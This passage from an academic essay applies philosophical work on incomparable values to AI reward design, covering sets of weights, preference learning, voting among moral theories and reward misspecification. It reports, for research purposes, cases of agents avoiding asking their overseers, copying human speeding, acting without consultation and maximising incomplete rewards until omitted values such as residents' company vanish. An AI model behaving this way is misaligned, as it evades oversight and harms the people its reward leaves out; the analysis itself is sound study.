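The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined somebody choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, and Raz thought that it needn't be. Ruth Chang named this reasoning the small-improvement argument. To apply it to the frail man, let A-plus be the walk into town with a few more minutes outdoors, worth (3.1, 1):

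- A is neither better nor worse than B.
- A-plus is better than A.
- A-plus is not better than B.
- Therefore A and B are not equally good, because anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other.

A-plus seems clearly better than A, since the man gains some independence and loses no safety. The claims about B are judgements about the case, and someone who thinks a few more minutes outdoors tip the balance will reject the argument here. But to avoid incomparability altogether, she would have to believe that a small improvement tips the balance in every pair that seems to resist ranking. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (Rabinowicz, 2009) quotes Raz, who called a one-sided improvement of this kind "the mark of incommensurability". He added that some incomparable options might lack this mark, so its absence doesn't prove that two options are comparable.

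If the premises are true, no weighted sum can represent them. With weights $w_1$ for independence and $w_2$ for safety, A totals $3w_1 + w_2$ and B totals $w_1 + 3w_2$. These totals are equal only if $w_1 = w_2$. In that case A-plus totals $4.1w_1$ and B totals $4w_1$, so A-plus is better than B. With any other weights, either A or B is better than the other.

A more complicated formula doesn't help. Let $u$ be any function that gives each plan a single number. If neither $A$ nor $B$ is better, then $u(A) = u(B)$, and if neither $A^+$ nor $B$ is better, then $u(A^+) = u(B)$. Then $u(A^+) = u(A)$, although $A^+$ is better than $A$. Lists of numbers in lexicographic order also fail, because they too rank or tie every pair.

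With weights of one half, a robot that keeps the single number but ignores small differences still cannot prefer A-plus to A while having no preference between A-plus and B. A and B are both worth 2 and A-plus is worth 2.05, so the robot would have to count a difference of 0.05 in the first comparison and ignore the same difference in the second.

### Parity, vagueness or ignorance

Chang thinks that options like these stand in a fourth relation, *parity*, besides better, worse and equally good. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, gets slightly less creative at each step, and ends with somebody clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect can't turn comparable things into incomparable ones, so Mozart must be comparable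 with everyone in the series, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this exploits the vagueness of "comparable with". The same kind of argument would make a single grain of sand a heap, since removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap.

If the man's plans are on a par, the robot may be justified in choosing either, and further research will not reveal the correct relative weights for independence and safety.

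John Broome instead attributes these cases to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the matter. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that A-plus is better than B. The premise that A-plus is *not* better would then not be true. Espinoza (2008) concludes in *The small improvement argument* that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy.

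Broome goes further and argues that vagueness rules out incomparability. He relies on a "collapsing principle": if it is false that $y$ is better than $x$, but not false that $x$ is better than $y$, then $x$ is better than $y$. If we improve the man's walk little by little, we eventually reach a plan Z for which it is vague whether Z is better than B or incomparable with it. B can't be better than Z, because Z is better than A and B is not. The principle then implies that Z is better than B, which contradicts the assumption that the case is vague. Broome resolves the contradiction by rejecting incomparability rather than vagueness.

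Erik Carlson's counterexample to the collapsing principle involves two philosophers, Alf and Beth, who are equally good except that Alf also has rhetorical skill. It is vague whether rhetorical skill makes somebody a better philosopher, but it certainly doesn't make anybody a worse one. So Beth is not better than Alf, and it is vague whether Alf is better than Beth. The collapsing principle, however, implies that Alf is definitely better. Rabinowicz finds the counterexample convincing, but Broome doesn't. I agree with Rabinowicz, though this only removes Broome's argument against incomparability. Any particular hard case could still be a vague one.

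Vagueness is the easiest explanation for a designer to accept, because it lets her pick one weight within the vague range, as long as she doesn't claim it is the only correct one. Similarly, a legislature isn't wrong to set the age of adulthood at 18, even though 18 and one month would have worked just as well.

The remaining possibility is that one plan is better and we don't know which. Suppose the right weight on independence is either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability, and safety gets the rest. A-plus is then worth 2.05 on average and B is worth 2, so a robot that maximises expected value picks A-plus. If it could learn the right weight first, it would choose B in one case (worth 2.2) and A-plus in the other (worth 2.26), for an average of 2.23. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.18 in value to learn the weight. Under parity, there is no right weight to learn. Wang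 thinks ignorance can't fully explain the difficulty, because the choice would stay hard for somebody who knew all the consequences. That is plausible, but such a person might still not know how much each consequence matters.

### A set of weights

In Rabinowicz's own model, one option is better than another if everyone is rationally required to prefer it, and two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. He represents this with the set of all permissible preference rankings and counts $x$ as better than $y$ only if $x$ ranks above $y$ in all of them.

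For a multi-objective agent, each permissible ranking can come from a different set of weights. Let the admissible weights on independence run from 0.4 to 0.6, with safety getting the rest:

| Plan | Total at 0.4 | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 1) | 1.8 | 2 | 2.2 |
| A-plus (3.1, 1) | 1.84 | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| B (1, 3) | 2.2 | 2 | 1.8 |

A-plus beats A at every weight, but neither always beats B or always loses to it. A single score for each plan could not produce this pattern. The pattern is easy to check because each plan's total changes linearly with the weight, so a plan that beats another at both ends of the range also beats it everywhere in between.

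The range of weights also determines how large an improvement has to be before it matters. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, the walk into town becomes better than the garden once its independence score exceeds 4. With weights from 0.49 to 0.51, a score of about 3.08 is enough, so A-plus would beat B. The designer now has to find two exact limits instead of one exact weight, and the judgement she is trying to represent is no more exact about the limits. If every positive weight were admissible, the model would reduce to Pareto dominance, which can't rank preventing the Holocaust above getting a piece of cake.

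Other ways of representing gaps are less reliable. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that scalar rewards assume completeness, and they suggest alternatives that include interval-valued utilities and lists of rewards. An agent with intervals could prefer one option to another only if its whole interval lies higher. Suppose B-plus is a slightly safer stroll, (1, 3.1), and each improved plan beats its original, but neither A nor A-plus is better or worse than B or B-plus. Because A-plus is not better than B, the bottom of A-plus is no higher than the top of B, and so is below the bottom of B-plus. Because B-plus is not better than A, the bottom of B-plus is no higher than the top of A, and so is below the bottom of A-plus. Each bottom would have to be below the other, so intervals cannot represent these preferences, although a set of weights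 can.

Sets of weights also give a sensible answer to a puzzle by the philosopher Caspar Hare. Somebody tosses a coin, and the robot has to choose between two gambles on it:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | A-plus | B-plus |
| Y | B | A |

Whichever way the coin lands, the plan from X is incomparable with the plan from Y, and so no better than it. But X gives an even chance of each improved plan and Y gives an even chance of each original, so Hare thinks one should choose X. The robot chooses X if it averages the totals under each weight before comparing, because X is then worth 2.05 and Y 2 at every admissible weight.

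Deciding which plans to rule out is harder when there are more than two. Suppose the robot could also follow the man into town at a distance, for a score of (1.9, 1.9). This compromise totals 1.9 at every weight, which beats A at 0.4 and B at 0.6, so neither plan is better at every weight. Yet at each weight, at least one of them has a higher total. A rule that excludes an option only if some alternative is better at every weight keeps the compromise, but a rule that requires an option to be best at some weight excludes it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers both kinds of rule. The stricter one has the same fault as linear scalarisation, which never sent the delivery robot along the fringe of the square.

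### Whether an optimiser can recognise a hard choice

Wang argues that current AI agents can't identify incomparable options, because their designers build them as optimisers. An agent that scores options with a weighted sum always finds that one is better or that they are tied. An agent that computes a Pareto front lists both of the man's plans, but it would also list both if they were equal. Wang proposes using an ensemble of reward models with slightly different weights, and counting a choice as hard when the models disagree.

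Wang's ensemble is equivalent to a set of weights, and each model in it is an ordinary optimiser. The limitation therefore lies in having a single objective, or in stopping at the Pareto front. Wang doesn't test whether the ensemble is feasible, but much of what it needs already exists. Algorithms that compute the convex hull find the best policy for every weight, so a designer could run one and look only at the admissible range of weights.

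The ensemble has its own limitation, because the robot could never treat a little more safety as exactly making up for a little less independence. Wang expects the ensemble to report equality when options are completely identical. With two values this is the only time it can, because two plans that tie at two different weights must have the same independence and the same safety.

Large language models complicate the argument, because they can describe a choice as hard and explain why. Wang replies that such a model predicts text and doesn't weigh the objectives, and that behaviour alone can't distinguish incomparability from equality or uncertainty. The claim about equality seems too strong. One could offer an agent each pair of plans many times. If it splits its choices evenly between A and B, still splits them about evenly between A-plus and B, but always takes A-plus over A, then it isn't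 treating A and B as equal. But an agent that was unsure of the right weight and guessed afresh each time would behave the same way, so Wang is right about uncertainty.

### Data that force a choice

The same ambiguity affects what agents learn from people, because a choice doesn't show why the person made it. Wang points out that someone who books a trip to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and then talked themselves into a preference.

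Benavoli and colleagues model a robot that can replace the present arrangement with a new one, do nothing, or ask a person who can approve the change or switch the robot off. The robot tries to maximise the person's utility, which it learns from her past choices. If she never makes mistakes, asking her is always at least as good as the alternatives. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the robot is certain of her utility, it always does better by relying on its own estimate than by asking.

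Now suppose that she never makes mistakes but cares about two things, and that somebody forces her to choose between incomparable options. Benavoli and colleagues assume that she weighs the two values against each other with a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. She then picks $x$ over $y$ with a probability of roughly

$$\Phi\left(\frac{t\,d_1 + (1-t)\,d_2}{\tau\,|d_1 - d_2|}\right)$$

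The terms $d_1$ and $d_2$ are how much better $x$ is than $y$ on the first and second values, $t$ is her average weight on the first value, and $\tau$ measures how much that weight varies. The function $\Phi$ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is 0. With $t = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.1$, she picks A over B half the time, A-plus over B 55 per cent of the time, and A-plus over A almost always.

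A robot that assumes a person has a single utility function treats reversals in her choices as mistakes. If it is also certain of her utility, it stops asking her. Benavoli and colleagues infer that the usual method of aligning language models, which requires people to say which of two answers is better, is "flawed from the start".

That verdict is stronger than their results support. The robot stops asking only if it has no uncertainty about the person's utility, which they advise against. If it is uncertain, asking may still be worthwhile. Their remedy is to let people answer that two options are incomparable, but this guarantees only that no other action is better than asking on every value. Suppose the man's present routine is B and the robot is considering A-plus. If it asks, the person keeps B, because A-plus isn't better, and the result is (1, 3). If it acts without asking, the result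 is (3.1, 1). Neither result is better on both values, so the robot may send a frail man into town without consulting anyone. Benavoli and colleagues write that the robot takes no action in such cases, but this requires a further rule in favour of the present arrangement.

Adding a neutral answer is not enough either. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, describes a project that trained an image generator on 37,710 comparisons between pictures of public spaces, with criteria such as safety, comfort and accessibility. The researchers used majority votes to turn judgements on several criteria into simple preferences. In tests, people favoured the trained model's pictures over the original model's more often than the reverse, but many comparisons were still neutral. Mushkani notes that a neutral answer may reflect a balanced trade-off, or it may mean that the picture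 doesn't show enough to judge.

Wang doubts that most people could reliably use a separate button for "incomparable", since telling incomparability from indifference takes conceptual training. Two follow-up questions might avoid the problem. Someone who answers "neither" for A and B could then compare A-plus with B and A-plus with A. If she answers "neither" for A-plus and B but picks A-plus over A, her answers show that A and B are not equal for her, even if she has never heard of incomparability. They don't show whether she is unsure of her own weights, and the method requires two extra questions for each neutral answer.

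### Choosing without a ranking

A set of weights can represent the gap between two options, but someone still has to choose between them. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that this problem is fatal to any fixed specification of values. Drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, the paper concludes that there are no correct weights to find. Keeping a Pareto front only postpones the choice, because the agent must eventually select one policy. It can use a hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily, or ask a human every time. Spizzirri regards picking arbitrarily as giving up the claim to be aligned, and asking a human every time doesn't scale.

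Berlin's claim is about values, but a reward function needs only a ranking of options. Getting from his claim to the conclusion that some options can't be ranked requires something like the small-improvement argument, which Spizzirri doesn't supply. It is also unclear why an arbitrary pick should count as misalignment. People make such picks too, and we don't think the clarinettist betrayed her values by not becoming a lawyer. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that a choice is justified if no alternative is better. By that standard, the robot does nothing wrong by choosing A or B, but it would be wrong to choose A when A-plus was available.

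Arbitrary choices become more worrying when a machine makes them for many people. If a company sets the weight on independence at 0.49, every client with these two plans stays in the garden, and at 0.51 they all go into town. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that an agent with complete preferences would steer people towards certain careers, for example, before those people had formed their own preferences. Tossing a coin for each client would avoid this uniformity, but then two people in the same situation would get different routines for no reason.

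Tossing a coin at every decision can also lead the robot to make a series of choices that leaves the man worse off. Suppose he has A-plus, and the robot is offered a switch to B and then a switch from B to A. Each switch is permissible, because neither option is better than the other. But after both switches he has A, which is worse than A-plus. A robot that tosses a fair coin at each offer makes both switches a quarter of the time. If somebody then charged a small fee to restore A-plus, the robot would have reason to pay it, and the cycle could start again. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses an argument of this kind to defend completeness as a requirement of rationality.

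Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, reply that an agent can protect itself by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. A robot that has given up A-plus for B would then refuse A. The rule works, but it makes the robot's choice depend on its past, since another robot that had B from the start could accept A. Gustafsson's argument assumes that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. Whether or not rationality requires this, the robot's policy can follow the rule only if its state includes the options it has turned down.

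Broome reaches a similar conclusion about people. In his view, someone who chooses law over a good musical career has thereby also chosen it over a worse one, and should keep to that choice unless she is ready to disown it. Keeping to earlier choices also suits the frail man because it stops his routine from changing every week. But it also lets a choice made by chance constrain later ones. If a coin toss first put him in the garden, the rule would keep him from ever accepting plan A, provided he had once turned down A-plus, even though nobody decided that safety mattered more.

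Chang recommends that a machine facing a hard choice stop and wait for human input. Wang objects that this would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car, which may face many such choices in a single trip and has no time to wait for a person to decide. A daily routine leaves plenty of time to ask, and the obvious person to ask is the man himself.

Wang distinguishes picking an option from *resolving* a hard choice, in which a person deliberates until he forms a new preference. The standard example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. By choosing, he would also have partly decided what kind of person to be. Wang argues that no existing AI agent can resolve a hard choice, because agents don't revise their own objectives as people do. Wang also doubts that we should want them to, since an agent that can change its objectives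 may change them for the worse.

The robot doesn't need that ability if the man has it. Once he decides he would rather risk a fall than give up his walks, there is a reason for plan A that the scores for independence and safety didn't include. But the robot would be wrong to conclude that the correct weight on independence was above 0.5 all along, and to send the next resident into town on that basis.

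## Learning values and their weights from people

The frail man can tell the robot what he has decided. Designers who can't write a reward by hand hope to learn much more than that from people. They need to learn a value's *grounding*, meaning what it amounts to in a given situation, such as how unsafe a walk into town is, and they need to learn its weight. Someone's overall choices don't separate the two, because those choices depend only on the product of reward and weight.

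### Asking before acting

An early proposal treated the whole ethical reward as unknown. In "Cake or Death", a problem that Abel and colleagues took from Stuart Armstrong, an agent is unsure whether it is ethical to bake people cakes or to kill them, and assigns each possibility a probability of 0.5. It can bake a cake for one person, which is worth 1 if baking is ethical, or kill three people, which is worth 3 if killing is ethical. The wrong act is worth 0. Baking therefore has an expected value of 0.5 and killing has an expected value of 1.5. The agent asks first, because asking and then acting on the answer has an expected value of 2.

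Armstrong found that an agent maximising its current mixture of the two utilities might avoid asking which one is right if it foresaw that the answer would change the mixture. Abel and colleagues prevent this by treating the true utility as a hidden fact about the world. The agent's goal then stays fixed, and an answer changes only its beliefs about that goal.

The agent still asks only when the penalty for asking is small. If the penalty were 0.6, asking would be worth 1.4 and the agent would kill three people without asking. In a second example, a robot has to fetch an object from a burning room and doesn't know whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. Abel and colleagues conclude that it should ask, at a penalty of 0.5, but their own figures favour taking a detour round the fire without asking. The detour is worth 5.7 whatever the owner prefers. Asking is worth at most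 5.2 if she prefers the robot and 6 if she prefers the object, which averages 5.6 at even odds.

### Weights from comparisons

Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, learn groundings and weights in separate steps. The first step uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward that would explain somebody's behaviour, to turn each expert's demonstrations into a reward function. In the second step, the system shows a person pairs of the agent's own runs and asks which is better. It assumes that she picks run $\tau_1$ over run $\tau_2$ with probability

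$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{r}(\tau_1)-\mathbf{r}(\tau_2))}}$$

where $\mathbf{r}(\tau)$ lists a run's total rewards and $\mathbf{w}$ lists the weights. Each answer makes some weights more likely and others less, and the system chooses questions for which either answer would rule out many candidates.

In one test, six people were lost in a building with a fire. The agent had a hand-written reward for time spent at the extinguisher and a learned reward for helping people. After 25 comparisons, it saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. A standard method that learns a single reward from comparisons saved 5.62 people but spent only 12 steps at the extinguisher, even after 1,000 comparisons. (It didn't have the hand-written reward, which accounts for some of the gap.)

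A second test used two sets of demonstrations, one of helping people and one of cleaning, and both avoided breaking vases. When comparing the agent's runs, the researchers always chose the one that broke more vases, but the agent still learned to break fewer because no mixture of two rewards that both penalise breakage can reward it. This protects the agent from a malicious supervisor, but it also means that no choice of weights can correct a mistake that all the demonstrators share.

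Computer programs supplied all the demonstrations and answers in these tests. When one answer in ten was random, the agents matched the intended priorities much less closely.

In the formula, the size of the inferred difference also depends on how reliably people choose. It is 2.2 if they pick one run over another 90 per cent of the time, and 4.6 if they pick it 99 per cent of the time. But people prefer a saved life to a lost one, and a clean floor to a dirty one, almost every time, so those comparisons don't show how much more a life matters. Learning that requires questions that trade lives against clean floors. If nobody ever chooses the floor, even those answers show only that the weight on lives is above some minimum.

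### Groups with different weights

Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, objects that most alignment research treats preferences as "monolithic". *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* drops this assumption only in part. It supposes that people in a society nearly agree on what safety or comfort means (the groundings) but disagree about how much each matters (the weights).

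Each person compares two runs, saying which better fits each value and which is better overall. The answers about each value train a neural network that serves as that value's reward function. The overall answers are used to sort people into groups, each with its own set of weights. Starting from several candidate sets, the algorithm assigns each person to the set that best predicts their answers, adjusts the weights and networks to fit better, and repeats. A grouping scores higher when its predictions are accurate and the groups' rankings clearly differ. Meanwhile, an agent learns a policy for each set of weights, and people compare the runs these policies produce.

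The researchers tested this in two simulated worlds. In the first, firefighters balance professionalism against "proximity", which means saving lives whatever the consequences. This world had 15 simulated people with five different sets of weights. The second used the car from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which balances safety, comfort and achievement, and had 28 people with 14 sets of weights. Each person supplied 200 comparisons for each value and another 200 for overall preference. The researchers kept half of these comparisons for testing. The loss in the table is how far the learned policies fall short of the best ones at the weights where that gap is largest.

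| Method | Overall choices predicted, firefighters | Overall choices predicted, car | Loss, firefighters | Loss, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of comparisons | 91.5% | 77.1% | 46.7 | 18.6 |
| New comparisons, people grouped afterwards | 92.2% | 89.0% | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| New comparisons, people grouped during learning | 96.8% | 90.8% | 0.2 | 1.5 |

The first two methods predicted the firefighters' choices about equally well, but the first produced useless policies. A reward can correctly rank the runs people have compared and still fail on the runs an agent produces when maximising it.

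The full method found four or five groups of firefighters, which is close to the true number, but only four to six groups of car users, even though the car users had 14 different sets of weights. It also learned some values better than others. In the car world, it correctly predicted 88 per cent of the comparisons about safety and 75 per cent of those about comfort.

The simulated people all judged safety by the same hidden reward and combined their values by a weighted sum. The tests therefore show that the algorithm can recover this structure where it exists, but not that real people's values have it. One resident of a nursing home may call a walk unsafe because she might fall, and another because she would be alone. An algorithm that assumes they mean the same thing by "unsafe" would treat their disagreement as error. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) tried a forerunner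 of the method on real data about travel decisions in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, but these were single choices, not sequences of actions.

### Numbers from models and from traffic

Intuition, whether programmers' or the public's, may be a poor source for the numbers in a reward function. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, note that the collision penalty in published rewards for self-driving cars ranges from −10 to −1,000. They suggest using the mathematical models experts already use. For a drone over a game reserve, for example, they model predator and prey populations with and without the drone, and penalise the difference.

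They compared the two approaches on this drone and two others, one that drops emergency aid and one that carries a defibrillator. They tested each drone on five maps, with five hand-set rewards and one modelled reward per map, for a total of 90 experiments. They report that the modelled rewards were more consistent than their hand-set ones and outperformed them.

A model can make the facts in a reward function more accurate, but people still have to decide how to use them. For the aid drone, Rigley and colleagues predict the lives lost, people affected and damage costs in each area, and multiply the three to estimate the need for aid. If two areas both have a population figure of 10,000, but one has a GDP figure of 100 and the other 200, the formulas without their land-area term predict about 3 per cent fewer deaths and 3 per cent fewer people affected in the richer area, but 70 per cent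 more damage. The richer area's score is therefore 61 per cent higher, and the drone favours it even though fewer people are likely to die there. The researchers say that their method doesn't replace moral philosophy, and the decision to multiply the predictions is a moral choice about how to weigh damage against deaths and people affected, which the disaster model can't determine.

Another approach is to learn from what people already do. Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *HAVA*, combine written rules, which the agent can't break, with social norms learned from data, which it can break at a cost. The agent has a "reputation" $w$ between 0 and 1, which changes at each step:

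$$w_{t+1} = \min\{\,w_t + \alpha(e^{w_t}-1) + 0.001,\ \delta_t\,\}$$

Here $\delta_t$ is 1 if the latest action complied with all the norms and lower if it didn't, and $\alpha$ sets how fast a lost reputation recovers. The agent's task reward is multiplied by $w$ when it is positive and by $2-w$ when it is negative.

This approach replaces the ethical weight with a period of forgiveness, so the penalty for a violation depends on when it happens. In a small test world where the norm was to keep off a lawn, when reputation recovered in four steps, the most direct route across the grass was worth 86 and going round was worth 67. When recovery took nine steps, the direct route was worth −8. The agent collects its main reward on arrival, so trespassing lowers its total reward only slightly if its reputation recovers by then.

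In the main experiment, simulated human drivers took about 22 seconds to cross a busy road junction. An agent with only the written rules took 15 seconds and accelerated so abruptly that Varys and colleagues call its driving unacceptable. An agent with only the learned norms accelerated more gently but drove through without giving way. With both sets of norms and a slow enough recovery, the agent drove much like the humans.

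### From habits to norms

The agent that had only the learned norms also copied the drivers' speeding. This illustrates the main objection to learning ethics from behaviour, that a habit isn't a norm. The combined agent kept to the speed limit only because someone had written it down as a rule. Varys and colleagues also call a policy "value aligned" if, wherever the rules and the learned norms allow a common action, its runs are statistically indistinguishable from the human ones. By that definition, a car that left cyclists more room than any human driver would be misaligned.

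Asking people what they approve of should give better evidence than observing what they do, since many drivers speed even though they think people shouldn't. But approval can also come from prejudice, self-interest or ignorance, and something isn't right just because people approve of it.

The best reply is that people's moral judgements are the only evidence we have. Moral philosophers test their theories against what John Rawls called "considered judgements", which are those we make when we are least likely to go wrong, for example when we are calm and have nothing to gain. The case against giving safety strict priority, for instance, depends on the judgement that ten million passengers shouldn't each lose almost ten hours to prevent one crash. Someone who rejects such judgements as evidence has no grounds for calling any reward function wrong.

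This reply justifies starting from people's judgements, but not treating them all as equally good data. A philosopher can discard a judgement after discovering that it rests on a prejudice. The learning methods above treat mistakes as random noise, which averages out as the data grow, but a shared bias does not average out. Suppose nine people in ten see nothing wrong with parking on the pavement because they have never had to get a wheelchair past a parked car. Learning from a million comparisons will then produce the same result as learning from a thousand, with more confidence.

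Correcting a shared bias requires knowing why people judge as they do. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* proposes an algorithm that extracts from data the reasons a norm doesn't apply in a given case. People could then inspect a reason and reject it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues more broadly that what people value is hard to represent with utility functions and preference orderings. Peschl and colleagues concede that technical methods alone can't determine which values an agent should have.

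### Votes at a traffic light

Even if everyone's judgements are sound, an agent that serves many people has to combine their priorities. Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023), in *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, begin with a traffic light that minimises the number of stops to cut emissions. In their simulation, it learned to keep one road green and the other red permanently, since each car on the red road then stops only once.

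They suggest letting the drivers vote. Every five seconds, the controller polls the cars approaching the junction on whether it should aim for, say, fewer stops or shorter waits for everybody. Majority voting gives the winning aim all the weight, so 49 drivers in a hundred may have no influence. Proportional voting would give the two aims weights of 0.51 and 0.49. Either way, a driver who slightly prefers shorter waits counts as much as one rushing to a hospital.

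Proportional weights also need a common scale for the two aims. On each aim, the controller converts the advantage $d$ of one light setting over the other into $1/(1+e^{-d})$, which lies between 0 and 1. But the result depends on the units. Suppose the votes are equal, a green light for the north road would save two minutes of waiting, and a green light for the west road would save three stops. The north road then scores 0.46 and the west road 0.54. If the designer measures waiting in seconds instead, the north road scores 0.52 and gets the green light.

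### Moral theories without a common unit

A designer who is unsure which moral theory is right needs a way to convert the units of one theory into those of another, but nobody knows how to do this. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) give each theory a *credence*, the probability that it is correct. They suggest taking credences from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey. However, a survey measures how many people believe a theory, and 60 per cent of people may believe one that has a much lower chance of being true.

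Their examples use a runaway trolley. Suppose it is heading for five people. The agent can push a large man in front of it, divert it towards two people on a side track, or do nothing. A utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed. A deontological theory, which judges acts by rules, counts only harm that the agent causes, and treats pushing as worse than diverting. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves the unit of each theory's scores open, so multiplying all of them by ten represents the same theory. With a credence of one half in each theory, the options score as follows:

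| | Push | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontological score | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | −2.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| The same, deontological scores × 10 | −20.5 | −6 | −2.5 |
| The same, utilitarian scores × 10 | −7 | −10.5 | −25 |
| Variance voting | −0.20 | 0.39 | −0.20 |
| Variance voting with a doomsday button | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

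*Expected choiceworthiness* multiplies each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory and adds the results. It is simple and selects the compromise, diverting the trolley, but a change of units can make any of the three options best. "Cake or Death" has the same weakness. If the theory in favour of cake were scored in slices, with ten to a cake, baking would be worth 5 and beat killing, which is worth 1.5.

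*Nash voting* avoids the problem of units by giving each theory a sub-agent with an equal budget of votes. The sub-agents cast votes for or against actions, and the system weights each vote by the credence in that sub-agent's theory. With only one decision to make, each sub-agent does best to use all its votes to get the outcome it prefers. At a utilitarian credence of 51 per cent, the agent pushes the man, and at 49 per cent it does nothing, whether the trolley is heading for five people or ten. It never chooses the compromise. When Ecoffet and Lehman put two dilemmas in one episode, the sub-agents had a reason to save votes for higher stakes, and the number of people at risk began to affect the agent's choices, but training was often unstable.

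*Variance voting* requires the votes to reflect each theory's actual scores. It subtracts the theory's average score from its score for each option, divides by the standard deviation, and weights the results by credence. Multiplying a theory's scores by ten then changes nothing, and the compromise can win. However, adding an option that every theory ranks last can change the result. If the agent could also press a doomsday button, which scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one, the button would raise the utilitarian standard deviation so much that the difference between two and five victims would almost vanish, and the agent would do nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman found this effect in a simpler version of the dilemma. They note that deleting the button would work here, since both theories rank it last, but that harder cases have no such obvious fix.

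The table applies variance voting to a single decision, whereas Ecoffet and Lehman average the variance over all the situations the agent meets. Averaging lets higher stakes count for more, but it makes the choice in one dilemma depend on the others. Suppose there is one person on the side track and nobody to push, and the credences are still equal. If the number of people on the main track is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10, the agent diverts the trolley to save seven. If the number ranges up to 100, it lets the trolley hit 58 people rather than divert it towards one.

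Some fault of this kind is unavoidable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, unless one predetermined theory decides everything, a voting rule that involves no chance must sometimes choose an option that every theory ranks below another, or let an irrelevant option change the result. The theorem doesn't apply to picking a theory at random, with a probability equal to its credence. But a theory with a credence of 0.1 per cent might recommend shutting down the internet for ever, and over a few thousand decisions it would almost certainly be picked.

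All these voting methods give theories influence in proportion to their credence, on the assumption that the theories' scores can't be put on a common scale. Ecoffet and Lehman acknowledge that such a scale may exist but be hard to find, and that researchers could infer it from what people think an agent should do when it is unsure. If people with equal credence in both theories would divert the trolley in the example, one deontological unit is worth between one-third and three utilitarian units. If they would start to divert it once more than four people were on the main track, one deontological unit is worth two utilitarian units. This works only if people's answers fit a single exchange rate, and they may not if someone would divert the trolley to save five people but never break a promise to save five others.

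## How a written objective departs from the consideration behind it

Even if people's answers gave a designer the right exchange rate between the values on her list, her reward could still miss what she cares about. Suppose she runs a nursing home with a robot that cleans, helps with meals and keeps residents company. She might forget to include company in the reward, or measure it by the minutes the robot spends in residents' rooms, whether or not anyone there is awake. Or she might find a measure that works well on ordinary days but fails when a resident whose husband has just died wants to be left alone.

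*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) compares such gaps to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which someone delegates a task to an agent who may not act in her interests. A human carer would probably sit with a lonely resident even if her contract mentioned only cleaning and meals, but a robot that maximises a reward for those tasks gets no reward for keeping the resident company.

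### Considerations left out

Suppose the robot has ten hours a day for its three tasks, and each task is worth the square root of the hours it gets, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. The best plan gives each task three hours and twenty minutes, for a total value of $3\sqrt{10/3} \approx 5.48$. If the reward lists only cleaning and meals, the robot gives them five hours each and the residents get no company, which lowers the total value to $2\sqrt{5} \approx 4.47$.

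Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person wants as much as possible of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited. She gives a robot a reward that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase it. They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its lowest possible level. If any company were left, the robot could trade some of it for more cleaning and earn a higher reward.

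The harm may not show at first. Suppose the robot begins by spending eight hours on company and slowly shifts its time towards the tasks in its reward:

| Cleaning (hours) | Meals (hours) | Company (hours) | Reward | Value to residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.83 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2.83 | 5.28 |
| 3⅓ | 3⅓ | 3⅓ | 3.65 | 5.48 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4.00 | 5.41 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

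Reward and value rise together through the third row, so a designer who checks only the early results will think the reward works. By the last row, the residents are worse off than when the robot started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a model of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they reward only the first two, which are easier to measure. In the model, equal attention to all four goods gives a total of 20, while maximising revenue and engagement gives 14.1.

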